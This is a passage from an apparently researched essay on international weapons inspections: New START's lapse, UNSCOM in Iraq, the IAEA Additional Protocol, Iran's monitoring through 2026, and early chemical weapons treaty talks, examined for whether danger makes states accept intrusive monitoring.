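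New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit. In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that six months later there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

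Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer concerned the number of weapons and would not have brought inspectors back. Russia's ambassador in Geneva blamed Washington for ignoring such proposals, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report on Russian state television's website. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" but would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

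The years since 2022 are a good test of whether greater danger leads countries to allow inspections again, and so far it has not. The risk of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States was clearly higher after the invasion of Ukraine than in 2011, when inspections began under New START, yet inspections fell from eighteen a year to none. The weapons had not become much more destructive, but the danger from a hostile rival had grown, and this gave Russia a stronger reason to hide its bases.

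Fear could still have a delayed effect. The INF Treaty came four years after the Soviet walkout of 1983, and New START expired less than a year ago. But in those four years the Soviet Union also got a new leader and its relations with the United States improved, so even a recovery on the same schedule would be weak evidence that fear had caused it.

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'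 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Trump wants China to join any new treaty. In a statement before the meeting, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a sign of flexibility. But China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Like the Soviet Union in 1964, China has the smaller force and more to lose if a stronger rival finds out exactly where that force is.

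## Iraq under inspection, 1991–2003

Iraq, unlike the superpowers, could not easily refuse inspectors. It had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. On 3 April, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a ceasefire. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and all work on nuclear weapons, and to let inspectors check that it had done so.

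### What Iraq had to accept

Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA would deal with nuclear work. Inspectors could visit the sites on Iraq's list and any others UNSCOM chose. The embargo on Iraqi exports would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. The United States could keep the embargo in place by itself with its veto in the Council.

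UN officials then drafted the inspectors' powers. Iraq at first rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty, but signed on 14 May under an implicit threat of renewed war (Tucker 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Inspectors could enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could keep documents, take photographs and samples, interview staff, install cameras and fly over the country. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice. Iraq gained no right to inspect anyone in return, so the governments that wrote these rules did not have to consider, as Washington did in 1987, whether they could accept the same inspections themselves.

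UNSCOM depended on those governments for help. They lent it weapons experts, often from defence laboratories, for a few weeks at a time. The United States provided satellite intelligence and a U-2 spy plane. Tucker considered such help essential, because inspectors with a right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. But it also brought foreign intelligence services close to the inspections.

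### What the inspectors found and what they missed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, neither the IAEA nor American intelligence knew how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. American analysts could not explain the large saucer-shaped objects they had seen in photographs. An informant helped inspectors identify them as calutrons, electromagnets that enrich uranium by a method from the 1940s. In June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy carrying calutrons out of a military depot, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The discovery later led the IAEA to seek wider powers in other countries.

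A UN panel reviewed the results eight years later in *Letter dated 27 March 1999* (United Nations, 1999). UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. It had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed all the nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a weapon.

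Biological weapons were harder to find, and for four years Iraq denied having made any. According to Tucker, UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, in 1988. Iraq could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said that the rest had gone to regional clinics and that these had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the media had been bought in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, too large for clinics because the media spoil soon after opening. Inspectors also suspected a factory at Al Hakam that supposedly made pesticide. Its drying machine could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but well suited to infecting human lungs.

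In July 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied loading the agents into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records, lists his revelations, including biological warheads for missiles and a crash effort to build a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials rushed to disclose everything he might know. To shift the blame to him, they moved boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

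UNSCOM acknowledged in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it until then. Coe and Vaynman write that most of the biological programme came to light only through Kamel's chance defection, but this gives the inspectors too little credit, since their work on the growth media had helped force an admission a month earlier. Still, the inspectors had not found the warheads despite four years of unlimited legal access.

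The inspectors also missed that Iraq had largely disarmed. In 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have been its best evidence of having done so. By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was searching for weapons that no longer existed.

### The standoffs and the withdrawal

Kamel's revelations led UNSCOM to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. It concluded that the Special Security Organization had directed the concealment with help from the Special Republican Guard. These organizations also protected Saddam, and some of their sites were in or beside his palace grounds. As a result, the confrontations became less about weapons work and more about Saddam's guards.

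| | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **September 1991** | Nuclear design centre, Baghdad | Soldiers held inspectors in the car park for four days, then let them leave with documents on bomb design |
| **July 1992** | Agriculture Ministry | Iraq gave way after 17 days and a threat of force |
| **March 1996** | Irrigation Ministry; Republican Guard training centre | Inspectors got in after 18 hours and 11 hours |
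| **June 1996** | Five Guard bases around Baghdad | Iraq refused entry, then agreed to admit inspectors |
| **September 1997** | Special Security Organization site in a presidential area | Iraq refused entry |

In June 1996 Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, agreed with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, that Iraq would open all sites and UNSCOM would respect its "legitimate" security concerns, according to the Washington Institute. The obstruction continued after the agreement. During that month's standoffs, U-2 photographs had shown vehicles moving at guard sites beside the presidential areas. UNSCOM took this as a sign of concealment, but conceded that friction at such places was "in some ways understandable".

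In October 1997 Iraq gave the American inspectors a week to leave and demanded an end to the U-2 flights (Pollack, *Responding to Iraq*, 1997). In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special terms for eight presidential sites, where diplomats would accompany the inspectors. This form of managed access settled the dispute only briefly. On 5 August Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work, and the Security Council called this a "totally unacceptable contravention" of Iraq's obligations (United Nations, 1998).

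Iraq let the work resume in November after American and British threats, but the dispute soon started again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British aircraft began four days of bombing the next day. *Sanctions with Inspectors* says Saddam kicked the inspectors out. Ritter (2000), who had worked at the gates of Votkinsk before joining UNSCOM, writes in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that they were withdrawn, which is more accurate for December.

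The Security Council created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999, but Iraq kept it out for almost three years. By UNMOVIC's account, inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, as the United States prepared for war. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview. The main violation inspectors found was missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres. The United States invaded in March 2003. Its search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, concluded that Saddam had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild them.

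### Why a disarmed country blocked inspectors

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting his life and his rule. During the 1990s the United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors who searched a palace would learn how Saddam's guards protected him. To confirm that the Special Security Organization had stopped hiding weapons, inspectors would have to question the men responsible for his safety.

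Some of the evidence comes from Saddam, who recorded many of his meetings. On tapes captured after the invasion, he and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to the palaces, the Special Security Organization and similar sites.

Iraq would have blocked the same sites if it still had weapons to hide, because the men who guarded Saddam had also hidden the weapons. The pattern of blocked sites therefore can't show on its own whether Iraq was protecting him or weapons. The tapes and the failure to find weapons after the invasion rule out hidden weapons. Shortly before the 1998 bombing, Saddam assured his colleagues in private that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The pattern also does not hold for the early years. In 1991 and 1992 Iraq obstructed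 visits to nuclear sites and ministries, and in 1991 it was still hiding calutrons and bomb designs. Fear for the regime explains the standoffs of 1996–98 much better than it explains these earlier ones.

A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, argues for this partly from the FBI's interrogation of Saddam after his capture. He was then a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, so his account of his own motives may not be reliable. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found no evidence for the theory and ample evidence against it. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for it in the captured records. Iraq also publicly demanded in August 1998 that UNSCOM declare it disarmed, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff.

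*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the embargo. Saddam complained as early as August 1991 that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the chapter, fear of American intentions toward the regime matters most after 1998, whereas Coe and Vaynman apply it to the whole decade.

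The two explanations are compatible. Iraq stopped cooperating when it did because it despaired of sanctions relief, and before then it had most stubbornly defended the sites where it feared inspections would endanger the regime. Washington wanted to be rid of Saddam, so he could not trust it to lift the embargo or to ignore what inspectors learned about his bodyguards.

### Could inspection have proved a negative?

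According to Coe and Vaynman, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq was not pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman disagree, writing that enough inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility continuously, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost, despite an insurgency.

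This example shows that the truth could be found, but the Iraq Survey Group was working in an occupied country, where it could read captured archives and question officials who no longer answered to Saddam. No inspectorate could have had these advantages while he was in power. Tucker also thought in 1996 that saturating Iraq with monitors would far exceed the UN's resources, although the United States could presumably have paid for it.

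It was probably easier to show that Iraq was making no new weapons than that it had none left. UNSCOM had more than 300 sites in its monitoring system, including breweries, because a brewery's equipment can also grow bacteria. Its members believed that such monitoring could give adequate assurance if Iraq cooperated. Of its old weapons, Iraq said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard gas, and a dozen similar shells that inspectors recovered in 1997–98 still contained gas at least 94% pure. In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took the document away. Iraq had also burned records, which more inspectors could not have recreated even if they had searched more warehouses.

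The UN panel of March 1999 judged that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, but that complete verification might be "an unattainable goal". It called the amount of uncertainty to accept "a policy judgement", which is close to Gallagher's view of the test ban. Coe and Vaynman can grant this, because a deal in their model never needs perfect detection, but it does need a monitoring side that evidence can satisfy. They report that American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and based this almost entirely on presumption. Analysts thought Iraq was so good at hiding things that they did not expect to find direct evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing does little to reassure someone who reasons this way.

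Unrestricted access to the palaces and security offices might have changed their minds, but by early 2003 it would probably have come too late. That March, President Bush said privately that even if Saddam left the country, "we'll go in anyway".

### What pressure could obtain

Outside pressure forced Iraq to grant access it would never have offered. Threats of force preceded the agreement of May 1991, the end of the Agriculture Ministry standoff and the brief return of inspectors in November 1998. In November 1993, after two years of refusal, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of ending the embargo. Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in war, was afraid of bombing and poverty, and none of these concessions shows that it granted access because it feared a technology. Other governments feared its weapons and had the power to act on that fear.

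Outsiders' fear also made them ask for more access. The CIA later judged that Iraq's major concealment efforts ended in 1995, so the disclosures after Kamel's defection were largely genuine. But they also showed how well Iraq had lied, and UNSCOM responded by asking to see military sites and palaces. The more Iraq revealed, the more access outsiders thought they needed, until their requests might have gotten Saddam killed if granted. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the transparency requirement now exceeded what the security requirement allowed.

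Some observers conclude that the threats were too weak. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that Saddam felt free to delay inspectors because he expected nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited strikes. The inspectors' return in 2002, under threat of invasion, supports this. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which otherwise blames the lack of any believable promise of sanctions relief, admits that its theory does not explain why Saddam let them back in. A large enough threat could evidently open the country even to inspectors he distrusted, but it could not make him accept the last American demand, made 48 hours before the invasion, that he give up power and leave.

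## Nuclear safeguards after Iraq, and the inspection of Iran

Iraq was under nuclear inspection while it secretly built calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. Inspectors from the IAEA, which several writers propose as a model for an AI agency, visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check its reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA's members drew up much wider powers for inspectors, and most countries have since accepted them on their own territory. This is the clearest case since 1946 of alarm being followed by wider acceptance of intrusive monitoring.

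### Why inspectors saw so little before 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that it is not diverting nuclear material to bombs. A committee of governments settled the standard terms in 1970 and 1971. As in an audit, the state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, inspectors could examine only declared materials and certain areas of declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never done so at an undeclared site.

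West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without nuclear weapons had insisted on this limit. Their companies were competing with American and British ones to sell reactors and fuel, and the treaty did not require inspections in the United States or Britain. These states worried that inspectors would slow their plants down and carry trade secrets to competitors. In December 1967 Washington and London offered to open some of their civilian plants to inspectors, to show that they were not seeking a commercial advantage. The industrial states still wanted routine inspectors confined to "strategic points", places in a plant where inspectors could measure material as it passed, and they won that restriction.

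The Soviet Union badly wanted to rule out a West German bomb, but it refused to allow inspectors in its own factories. West Germany and Japan accepted inspectors but did not fear their own industries, so inspection was mostly a burden to them, and they kept that burden small.

### What the Additional Protocol added

A second alarm came from North Korea in 1992, when the IAEA's samples did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The next year, North Korea refused the agency's request to inspect two undeclared waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA then began a programme to strengthen safeguards. Some of the changes needed new legal authority, and the board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

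A state that accepts the protocol must tell the IAEA about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste sites, and give short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site (NTI, 2021). Under these rules, Iraq would have had to account for every building at Tuwaitha. States must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), and exports of specialised equipment.

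Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for particles of uranium or plutonium. A single particle, too small to see, can show how highly the uranium was enriched, and cleaning rarely removes every particle. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

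The protocol falls well short of anytime, anywhere inspection. Inspectors may not systematically check everything a state has declared, and away from nuclear sites they generally need a specific question to resolve before they can visit. The host can use managed access to protect commercial secrets. Concern about those secrets had shaped the old rules and persisted after the discovery of Iraq's programme, but it no longer kept inspectors out of buildings next to the ones they already inspected.

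### Who accepted it, and why

The IAEA (2025) reported that by 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, 138 of which also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons. A year later the number of states with both had risen to 140, after Somalia and Guinea joined them, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. India and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers bring the total with the protocol in force to 146.

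Fear of secret weapons programmes abroad explains the start of this process well. Japan and Germany had fought for narrow inspections around 1970, but both accepted wider ones after the secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea came to light. They wanted inspectors to be able to find the next such programme, and could hardly ask other countries to accept wider inspections without accepting them too. This is good evidence that danger makes intrusive monitoring acceptable, but only to governments with no weapons programme to expose.

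The light burden of accepting the protocol helps to explain why it spread so far. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), a list of members by country, includes Andorra and Antigua and Barbuda, which have very little to inspect. States with large nuclear industries also benefit, because the IAEA can cut down on routine visits once it is satisfied that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It had reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024 and was applying the streamlined system in 71 of them, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

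Some states also ratify the protocol to satisfy countries that offer them nuclear cooperation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United Arab Emirates promised to apply it in a 2009 agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology. Libya signed it in 2004 as part of giving up a secret weapons programme and ending its isolation. These governments accepted more monitoring to get reactors or better relations, and there is little sign that they had become more afraid of nuclear weapons.

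South Africa accepted more intrusive inspection as it came to feel less threatened. It had built six bombs, and dismantled them around 1990 as the war in Angola wound down and Soviet influence in the region faded. In 1993 it told inspectors they could go anywhere at any time, within reason, because it had nothing left to hide and wanted the world to believe that.

The main holdouts give reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the technology is. Brazil opposes making a voluntary protocol the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It also argues that the nuclear powers should disarm first. Brazil has long guarded the design of its centrifuges, and once screened them from inspectors with panels. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024. Egypt objects to taking on new duties while Israel, which has nuclear weapons, stays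 outside the treaty. Its refusal suggests that fear of a neighbour's bomb is not enough to make a state join.

States with nuclear weapons accept far less monitoring than states without them. The five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and according to JAEA's figures, the IAEA's 2024 conclusion about them covered only ten selected facilities. All five have additional protocols in force, but these are much weaker than the model protocol, and the American one lets the United States exclude anything that bears directly on national security. India, Pakistan and Israel admit inspectors only to particular plants, and North Korea has admitted none since 2009.

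### The 2015 deal with Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and by 2013 Iran was exporting about half as much oil as in 2011.

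In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations (a bomb needs about 90%), and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in the gas form that centrifuges use. It would also accept monitoring well beyond the Additional Protocol.

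| | What the IAEA could do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **Uranium concentrate** | Monitor all that Iran produced from ore | 25 years |
| **Centrifuge parts** | Keep the rotor tubes and bellows under surveillance | 20 years |
| **Enrichment** | Measure enrichment levels continuously at Natanz, and enter daily on request | 15 years |
| **Stored centrifuges** | Watch them with seals and cameras | 15 years |
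| **Other suspicious places** | Use the protocol, with a time limit on disputes | 15 years for the time limit |

The enrichment monitor at Natanz was a detector fixed to a pipe. It calculated the enrichment level of the uranium gas inside from the gas's gamma rays, pressure and temperature. Like the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, it let inspectors check compliance without learning how the equipment they were monitoring worked.

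The monitoring of mines and centrifuge parts was meant to make a secret enrichment plant harder to supply. Such a plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to build a second supply chain to run one. American officials estimated that the limits also lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one weapon, from two or three months to about a year. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that less detection is needed when a country would take longer to arm, so the longer timeline probably made a deal possible with less access than critics wanted.

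The critics focused on undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected one, it had to explain why, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. If they had not agreed after 14 days, a commission of the seven governments and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran must do, with at least five of the eight members in favor. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The United States, the three European governments and the European Union could win the vote without Russia or China.

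In 24 days Iran could have moved computers or cleared out a laboratory for testing explosives, but hiding work with uranium would have been harder. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Tehran months after Iran had emptied it. The 24-day limit was therefore adequate for detecting the production of fissile material, which is slow and bulky, but weak for detecting the smaller, quicker work of building that material into a weapon. Coe and Vaynman drew the same distinction between these two stages.

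In return, the UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, and the United States stopped penalising foreign companies for buying Iranian oil. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of its frozen money. Iran also kept the right to enrich uranium, which Washington had long resisted. Nothing in these terms suggests that Iran accepted monitoring because it had come to see its own centrifuges as dangerous. Israel and the Gulf states, which did fear Iran's centrifuges, were not parties to the deal and accepted no monitoring in exchange.

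### How Iran closed its sites again

The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 despite Iran's compliance. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019 but continued to allow most of the monitoring for almost two more years. In November 2020 assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, an attack Iran blamed on Israel, and its parliament quickly passed a law to cut inspectors' access unless sanctions relief returned.

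| | Where inspectors could go |
|---|---|
| **January 2016 to February 2021** | Declared nuclear sites, centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, and other places under the Additional Protocol |
| **February 2021 to June 2025** | Declared nuclear sites |
| **October 2025 to February 2026** | Declared sites that nobody had bombed |
| **June to November 2026** | The Bushehr power station |

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new plants. It began enriching uranium to 60% that April, and in 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

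In these years the danger rose while inspectors' access fell, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Iran was partly using both the danger and the access to bargain. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that Iran announced a fourfold increase in its monthly production of 60% enriched uranium after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution in November 2024. If a government closes its sites to frighten others into lifting sanctions, the loss of access helps cause the fear, which reverses the usual order in which fear leads to changes in access.

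On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The same day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection. The inspectors were due on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

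Access then partly recovered. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in late August, and on 9 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures covering all of Iran's declared facilities. European governments had meanwhile started the process of restoring UN sanctions, partly because Iran was not cooperating with inspectors. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the sanctions returned at the end of September and Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the board passed another resolution.

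Iran let inspectors visit undamaged sites, and by 27 February 2026 they had been to all of them except a power station in early construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites. Iran wrote that normal inspections there would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, answered that Iran's legal duties applied regardless.

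Iran's different treatment of damaged and undamaged sites fits the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector at a bombed plant would learn what had survived, which would help an enemy plan another strike. But Iran would also treat the sites differently if it wanted to keep its highly enriched uranium for a bomb, since it had stored much of this material in tunnels at Isfahan that were among the targets. As with Saddam's palaces, the pattern of refusals cannot show which motive matters more.

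American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped all inspections. For the second time in nine months, an attack had begun just before a planned step towards more access. Whatever the attackers' reasons, Iranian officials could conclude that opening their sites would not protect them. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 to avoid an invasion, but such a threat only works if the government believes that compliance will prevent the attack.

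### What inspectors can see in late 2026

Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June and 12–15 September 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the November board meeting that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. The IAEA counts Bushehr's three reactor units, two of them unfinished, as three of Iran's 22 declared facilities. The working reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so a visit there reveals little that matters to a weapons programme or to an enemy.

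The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency is supposed to verify such material every month, but it has not done so since the strikes and cannot say how much remains or where it is. It also does not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency is increasingly concerned about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

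The IAEA has been relying on commercial satellite photographs to monitor the bombed sites. In February it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but it could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked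 the agency to keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran may be using the reward as an excuse, but the risk it complains about is real. The IAEA relies on its staff to keep secrets, and a reward that large gives anyone who has seen the sites a reason to reveal what they know.

### What a new agreement would provide

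The only new agreement is a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026, with a target of 60 days for a final nuclear deal. In the version an American official read to reporters, printed in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two countries agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment for later talks. They also promised an "executive mechanism" to monitor the agreement, without saying who would run it or what it could inspect. The text contains no timetable for inspections, no right of access to bombed sites and no mention of the Additional Protocol.

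In return, the United States made offers that included an end to all sanctions under a final deal and a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction. Both countries also promised not to attack or threaten each other. On paper, these terms addressed both of Iran's stated grievances, the loss of sanctions relief and the danger of another attack.

The two governments disagreed about inspections almost immediately. After talks in Switzerland, Vice President JD Vance said the parties would discuss inspections that week, and Grossi said they "will indeed take place". An Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the attacked sites and that a final agreement would settle the matter (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The ceasefire broke down two weeks after it was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for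 drone attacks on ships and retaliated.

The 60-day deadline in the US-Iran memorandum passed in August without a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. In September an Iranian official said that efforts to revive it were under way (Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026)), but by November Iran was again refusing to discuss inspections while under threat. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring its inspectors back.

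A final deal would need more intrusive monitoring than the 2015 deal did. In 2015 the IAEA knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and could watch the stockpile shrink. Now it would have to find out what survived the bombing, and count centrifuges that Iran may have built in workshops closed to inspectors since February 2021. Iran would have to reveal much more to prove the same thing, and it has more reason than in 2015 to fear what an enemy could do with the information.

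## Chemical and biological weapons compared

The IAEA's inspectors look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which few industries use. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to find, because a company can adapt a pesticide plant to make nerve gas or use a vaccine plant to grow anthrax. Both kinds of weapon can kill large numbers of people, and largely the same governments negotiated over both in Geneva in the 1990s. They agreed to inspections only for chemical weapons, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out at military sites and chemical factories around the world.

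Chemical and biological weapons have much more in common than missiles and germs do, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether danger makes intrusive monitoring acceptable. If it did, nations would accept at least as much monitoring for biological weapons as for chemical ones, because gas drifts away within hours or days, but a contagious disease can spread to every country, including the one that released it.

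### From anytime, anywhere to managed access

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush brought an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons to Geneva. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he told delegates that weapons plants were hard to distinguish from ordinary chemical plants and that many countries could make the weapons in secret. Inspectors could watch a government destroy the stocks and factories it had declared, but it was harder to show that it had declared all of them. Bush proposed an "open invitation", under which each country would open all its military sites, and any other site its government owned or controlled, to inspectors at short notice. He admitted that this "would come at a price" and said the United States was willing to accept it.

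The United States offered to accept inspections before it had worked out whether it could tolerate them. President Reagan had authorised the proposal that month in a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), in which he also told officials to look for ways of protecting sensitive sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

The Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, said in July that the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. One obvious weakness was that the open invitation covered all of Soviet industry, because the state owned every factory, but left out private American companies. The draft still became the basis for the negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline*.

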